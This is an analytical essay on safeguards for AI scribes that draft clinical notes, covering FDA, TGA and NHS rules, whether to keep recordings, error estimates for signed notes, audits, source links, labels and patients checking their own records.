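The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the law excludes software for administrative support and for keeping patient records, and that, as of June, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device that uses generative AI. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA has previously treated help with documentation as administrative, but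 that its view of the full range of tools remains unclear.

The closest example to a generative scribe in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is software that drafts a summary of a radiologist's findings, which a professional should review, revise and finalise. The document also warns that automation bias gets worse when people are short of time. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on testing generative AI devices somewhat as medical schools test doctors, but such testing would not cover scribes that fall outside the definition of a device.

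Australia makes a similar distinction. GovTech Review's *TGA focusing on the therapeutic use of AI in health care* explains that the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), the national regulator, exempts scribes that only transcribe and translate. A scribe that offers a diagnosis or treatment the clinician didn't state is a medical device, and its supplier must register it. After a year of talks with companies, the TGA announced it would begin compliance action against suppliers of unapproved devices, according to The Medical Republic's *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns* (2026). The TGA also points out that software updates can change what a scribe does.

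### Deleting recordings or keeping them

Under NHS England's guidance, a hospital can delete the recording and transcript once a clinician has signed off the summary as accurate and adequate. It can keep them longer if it needs them to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy, but the guidance doesn't set a number of days. The privacy and data security sections of the American advice from the Joint Commission and CHAI cover encryption, access and permitted uses, but they don't set a retention period either.

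There are good reasons to delete the recording of a consultation. It contains far more than the note does, including remarks about relatives and things a patient would not want in a medical record. Hackers can steal stored audio, and a supplier may use it for its own purposes.

But deleting the recording at sign-off can remove the evidence of an error just as the error enters the record. Suppose Ruth's doctor overlooks a false statement in the note that she agreed to stop taking ibuprofen. Once he signs it, the hospital can delete the recording, which is the best proof that the statement is wrong. In England, Ruth has a right to a copy of the recording, and the hospital must pause deletion once she asks for it. But if she first reads the note a week later, the recording may already have been deleted.

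NHS England also expects hospitals to audit their notes, but an auditor without the recording will miss many errors in text that reads normally. A hospital that deletes everything at sign-off can therefore follow the advice on deletion but be unable to carry out a useful audit.

A reasonable compromise would be for the hospital to keep a small random sample of recordings, perhaps 2% for 90 days, with strict limits on access. It should draw the sample after doctors sign their notes, so that they can't take extra care with the notes somebody will check. It would also have to change what it tells patients, because under NHS England's suggested wording doctors promise that the recording "will be deleted once I have checked that the notes are accurate".

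A sample wouldn't help Ruth unless it included her visit. Keeping every recording for a month would help her, but the hospital would have to protect a much larger amount of sensitive material. Keeping only transcripts would be less intrusive and cheaper. However, if speech recognition had turned "disagreed" into "did agree", the transcript would seem to confirm the incorrect note.

### What a signature can be expected to do

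The dictation studies give little reason to rely on a clinician's signature alone to catch errors. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, physicians reviewing notes that transcriptionists had already edited reduced the number with a clinically significant error from 32 to 17. Breast imaging reports had far more major errors when radiologists corrected them alone than when transcriptionists typed them.

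This evidence carries over only roughly, because the doctor didn't compose the scribe's sentences and has to remember whatever the scribe left out.

Suppose a clinic produces 1,000 drafts, and 313 contain a failure by the strict standard that Fox and colleagues used. If clinicians correct the same share of flawed notes before signing as in Zhou's study (15 of 32), about 166 flawed notes enter the record.

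Both numbers could be very different. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's study of 385 consultations in which an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of AI notes, while clinicians working without software help found them in 6.2%. At the other extreme, Fox's lenient reviewer found something to correct in 96.5% of a sample of notes. In Biro's experiment with replies to patients, the average physician dealt with only a third of the faulty drafts. The last column is an invented best case.

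| Flawed drafts per 1,000 | Left if doctors clear a third | Left if they clear 15 of every 32 | Left if they clear four in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 (clinicians in the vendor's study) | 41 | 33 | 12 |
| 313 (Fox's strict panel) | 209 | 166 | 63 |
| 965 (Fox's lenient reviewer) | 643 | 513 | 193 |

The figures range from 12 to 643, and much of that range comes from differences in what reviewers count as an error. The drafts in the last row are no worse than those in the first.

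These figures aren't a forecast, even in the middle row. Zhou's physicians were checking mostly for wrong or missing words in their own dictation, while Fox's scribes wrote notes on test consultations that no doctor had to sign. The two studies also defined a serious error differently. Some of Fox's failures, such as a patient named after a chemotherapy brand, should be easier to spot than a missing "no". With a sample of only 32 notes, sampling error alone could also put the true share of flawed notes that physicians clear anywhere from about 31% to 64%, which would leave roughly 115 to 215 flawed notes in the middle row.

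A signature costs the hospital almost nothing extra, but who is answerable for the signed note may be less clear than it appears. NHS England describes liability for AI products as "complex and largely uncharted" and warns that it may fall on the hospital if no other party can be held liable.

### A second reader with the recording

The strongest evidence in the dictation record is for having a trained second reader check the note against the audio. This should also work well for misheard drug names, lost negatives and invented examinations in notes by generative scribes, because the reader can check each of these against what people said.

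It is less certain for omissions. A transcriptionist had to make the text match the dictation but never decide what belonged in it. Someone who listened to Ruth's whole visit would hear about the nosebleeds, but might need clinical training to realise that they matter in a patient on apixaban.

Cost is a serious objection to having a transcriptionist listen to an AI scribe's recordings. A doctor who sees 20 patients for 15 minutes each produces five hours of audio a day. If the same doctor dictated a two-minute summary of each visit, the transcriptionist would have only 40 minutes to listen to. At the $16 an hour that Susan Dooley estimated for a transcriptionist in 2015, listening once would cost about $80 a day for the scribe's recordings and $11 for the dictation. The transcriptionist would also hear everything the patients said.

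A hospital could instead save the second reader for the riskiest notes, such as those from visits that involve a new prescription, an interpreter or a telephone consultation. Fox's audit found many failures in medicines and allergies, so this approach is a sensible place to start, but nobody appears to have tested it.

### Audits and planted errors

Sampled audits are much cheaper. In radiology, they revealed problems well but fixed them less reliably. Cincinnati Children's Hospital found many errors by checking reports against the recordings. Scores in Chicago rose after colleagues began marking one another's reports, but error rates in Aberdeen barely changed.

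Checking notes against recordings should also work well for measuring scribes' errors, provided the recordings still exist. An audit of 100 signed notes would take at least 25 hours of listening if visits last 15 minutes. If it found errors in 17 notes, the true rate could plausibly be from about 11% to 26%. That is precise enough to reveal a serious problem, but showing that a software update cut the rate from 17% to 12% would take several hundred notes from before the update and as many from after it.

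Auditors need a written standard that stays the same from one audit to the next. Otherwise, a more lenient reviewer could make a scribe seem to improve when nothing had changed.

An audit that finds few errors in signed notes can't show whether the drafts were accurate or clinicians read them carefully. A hospital can measure how carefully clinicians read by planting errors in drafts and counting how many they catch, because it knows how many it planted. The dictation and copying programmes described earlier didn't do this, so the precedent for the method comes mostly from laboratory studies of proofreading, along with Biro's experiment.

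If a hospital tests a doctor by putting a false allergy into a real patient's draft note, the patient could be harmed if the doctor misses it. Simulated patients avoid that risk, but a doctor who knows it's a test may read more carefully than at the end of a long clinic. The result would then overstate how well the doctor usually catches errors.

### Links and labels

A scribe could link each sentence in the draft to the part of the transcript that supports it. NHS England suggests asking suppliers whether users can review the transcript. The closest precedent is the recommendation to link copied text to its source, but nobody appears to have tested how such links affect errors.

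Source links should work better for scribes than for copied text, because a scribe's link leads to the conversation, while a link from a copied line may lead only to another copy. Ruth's doctor could click on "agreed to stop ibuprofen" and see within seconds that Ruth had refused.

However, links from the note to the transcript don't show what the note left out. The software could highlight every part of the transcript that the draft didn't use, but that would be most of the transcript, because a note is much shorter than the conversation. Doctors might also take a link as proof that a sentence is correct and stop clicking through to check. If the hospital deletes the transcript at sign-off, the links will be useless to anyone who reads the note afterwards.

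Labels take even less work to add. NHS England recommends ending a letter with a statement that an ambient scribe helped to write it and a professional has reviewed it. The nearest precedents are coloured text for copied passages and the "dictated but not read" disclaimer, and there is no good evidence that either helped readers find errors. A label on a whole note also doesn't identify which details, such as a drug dose, a reader should question.

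Labels might be more useful for tracing errors. If a hospital learned that one version of a scribe kept confusing two drugs, it could search for every note drafted by that version, provided the labels identified the product and version. Fox and colleagues couldn't get a version identifier for any of the three scribes they tested. For scribes that aren't connected to the clinical system, NHS England gives the example code "Audio Dictation", which wouldn't distinguish a generative scribe's draft from ordinary dictation.

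### Patients as readers

Patients' access to their notes may be the safeguard that carries over best to generative scribes. Patients reported mistakes in Bell's survey and to Healthwatch England, including some that a professional had missed. Because patients are present for the whole conversation, they can notice omissions as well as false statements.

Stanciuc objects that patients make a poor final check because they are "least equipped to know what the note should have said". That is true of a creatinine result or a drug with an unfamiliar name, but Ruth knows better than anyone whether she refused to stop taking ibuprofen.

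The stronger objection is that patients read notes late or not at all. Some can't use an online record, and others can't read its language. Another clinician may have acted on the note by the time the patient opens it. Staff also have to investigate each complaint, and without a recording they may have only the doctor's word against the patient's.

England now has some of the rules needed for patients to help catch errors in scribes' notes. Clinicians must tell patients at the start of a session that they are using a scribe, and patients can ask the hospital to correct inaccurate information. Hospitals could also invite patients to check a short list of medicines, allergies and agreed plans soon after the visit.

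### The case against using the precedent

The strongest objection is that AI models improve much faster than dictation software did, so old error rates may soon be irrelevant. Better drafts would help. If a new model halved the number of flawed drafts in the example from 313 to about 157, fewer flawed notes would reach the record than the 166 that remained after doctors reviewed the original drafts, even if doctors caught none of the new model's errors.

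Software may also take over more of the checking. Fox and colleagues cite a 2026 test in which an AI checker with access to the patient's record agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in summaries of hospital stays. The test did not cover omissions, which are the hardest errors for software to detect.

But hospitals can't assume that the improvement has already happened. Fox's team collected most of its notes in August 2026, so its results describe recent products. The history of speech recognition suggests that fluent errors will last longest. Better language models removed most of the nonsense, and the errors that remained tended to read well. If scribes improve in the same way, their errors will become rarer but harder to spot, and the older evidence on fluent errors will become more relevant.

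A second objection is that doctors' own notes are full of errors, so it's unfair to hold AI scribes to a higher standard. Doctors do leave things out and record examinations that observers can't confirm. These errors are a good reason not to ban scribes or assume they have made records worse. They have little bearing on which safeguards work, since a second reader or an attentive patient could also catch errors in notes that doctors type themselves.

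A forgetful doctor affects only their own patients, but a fault in a popular scribe can appear in thousands of clinics at once. According to Stanciuc, health services in England use 27 different scribes. A shared fault should be easier to fix, but only if somebody is collecting reports of it.

Finally, time saved on notes may improve care enough to outweigh some errors. In a press release encouraging the use of scribes, the UK government listed shorter appointments, more attention to the patient and more people seen in emergency departments among the benefits. These gains are plausible, and a doctor looking at Ruth may notice a symptom they would miss while typing. But none of them measures patients' health, so there is no way yet to weigh them against the harm from errors.

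The objection is strongest against the expensive safeguards. Clinicians in the Hawaiian trial saved about 1.5 minutes per appointment, or half an hour a day for a doctor who sees 20 patients. At Dooley's 2015 estimate of $70 an hour for a physician, that time is worth $35 a day, less than half the cost of having a transcriptionist listen to every recording. Listening to a random 2% of the recordings would take about six minutes a day and cost less than $2.
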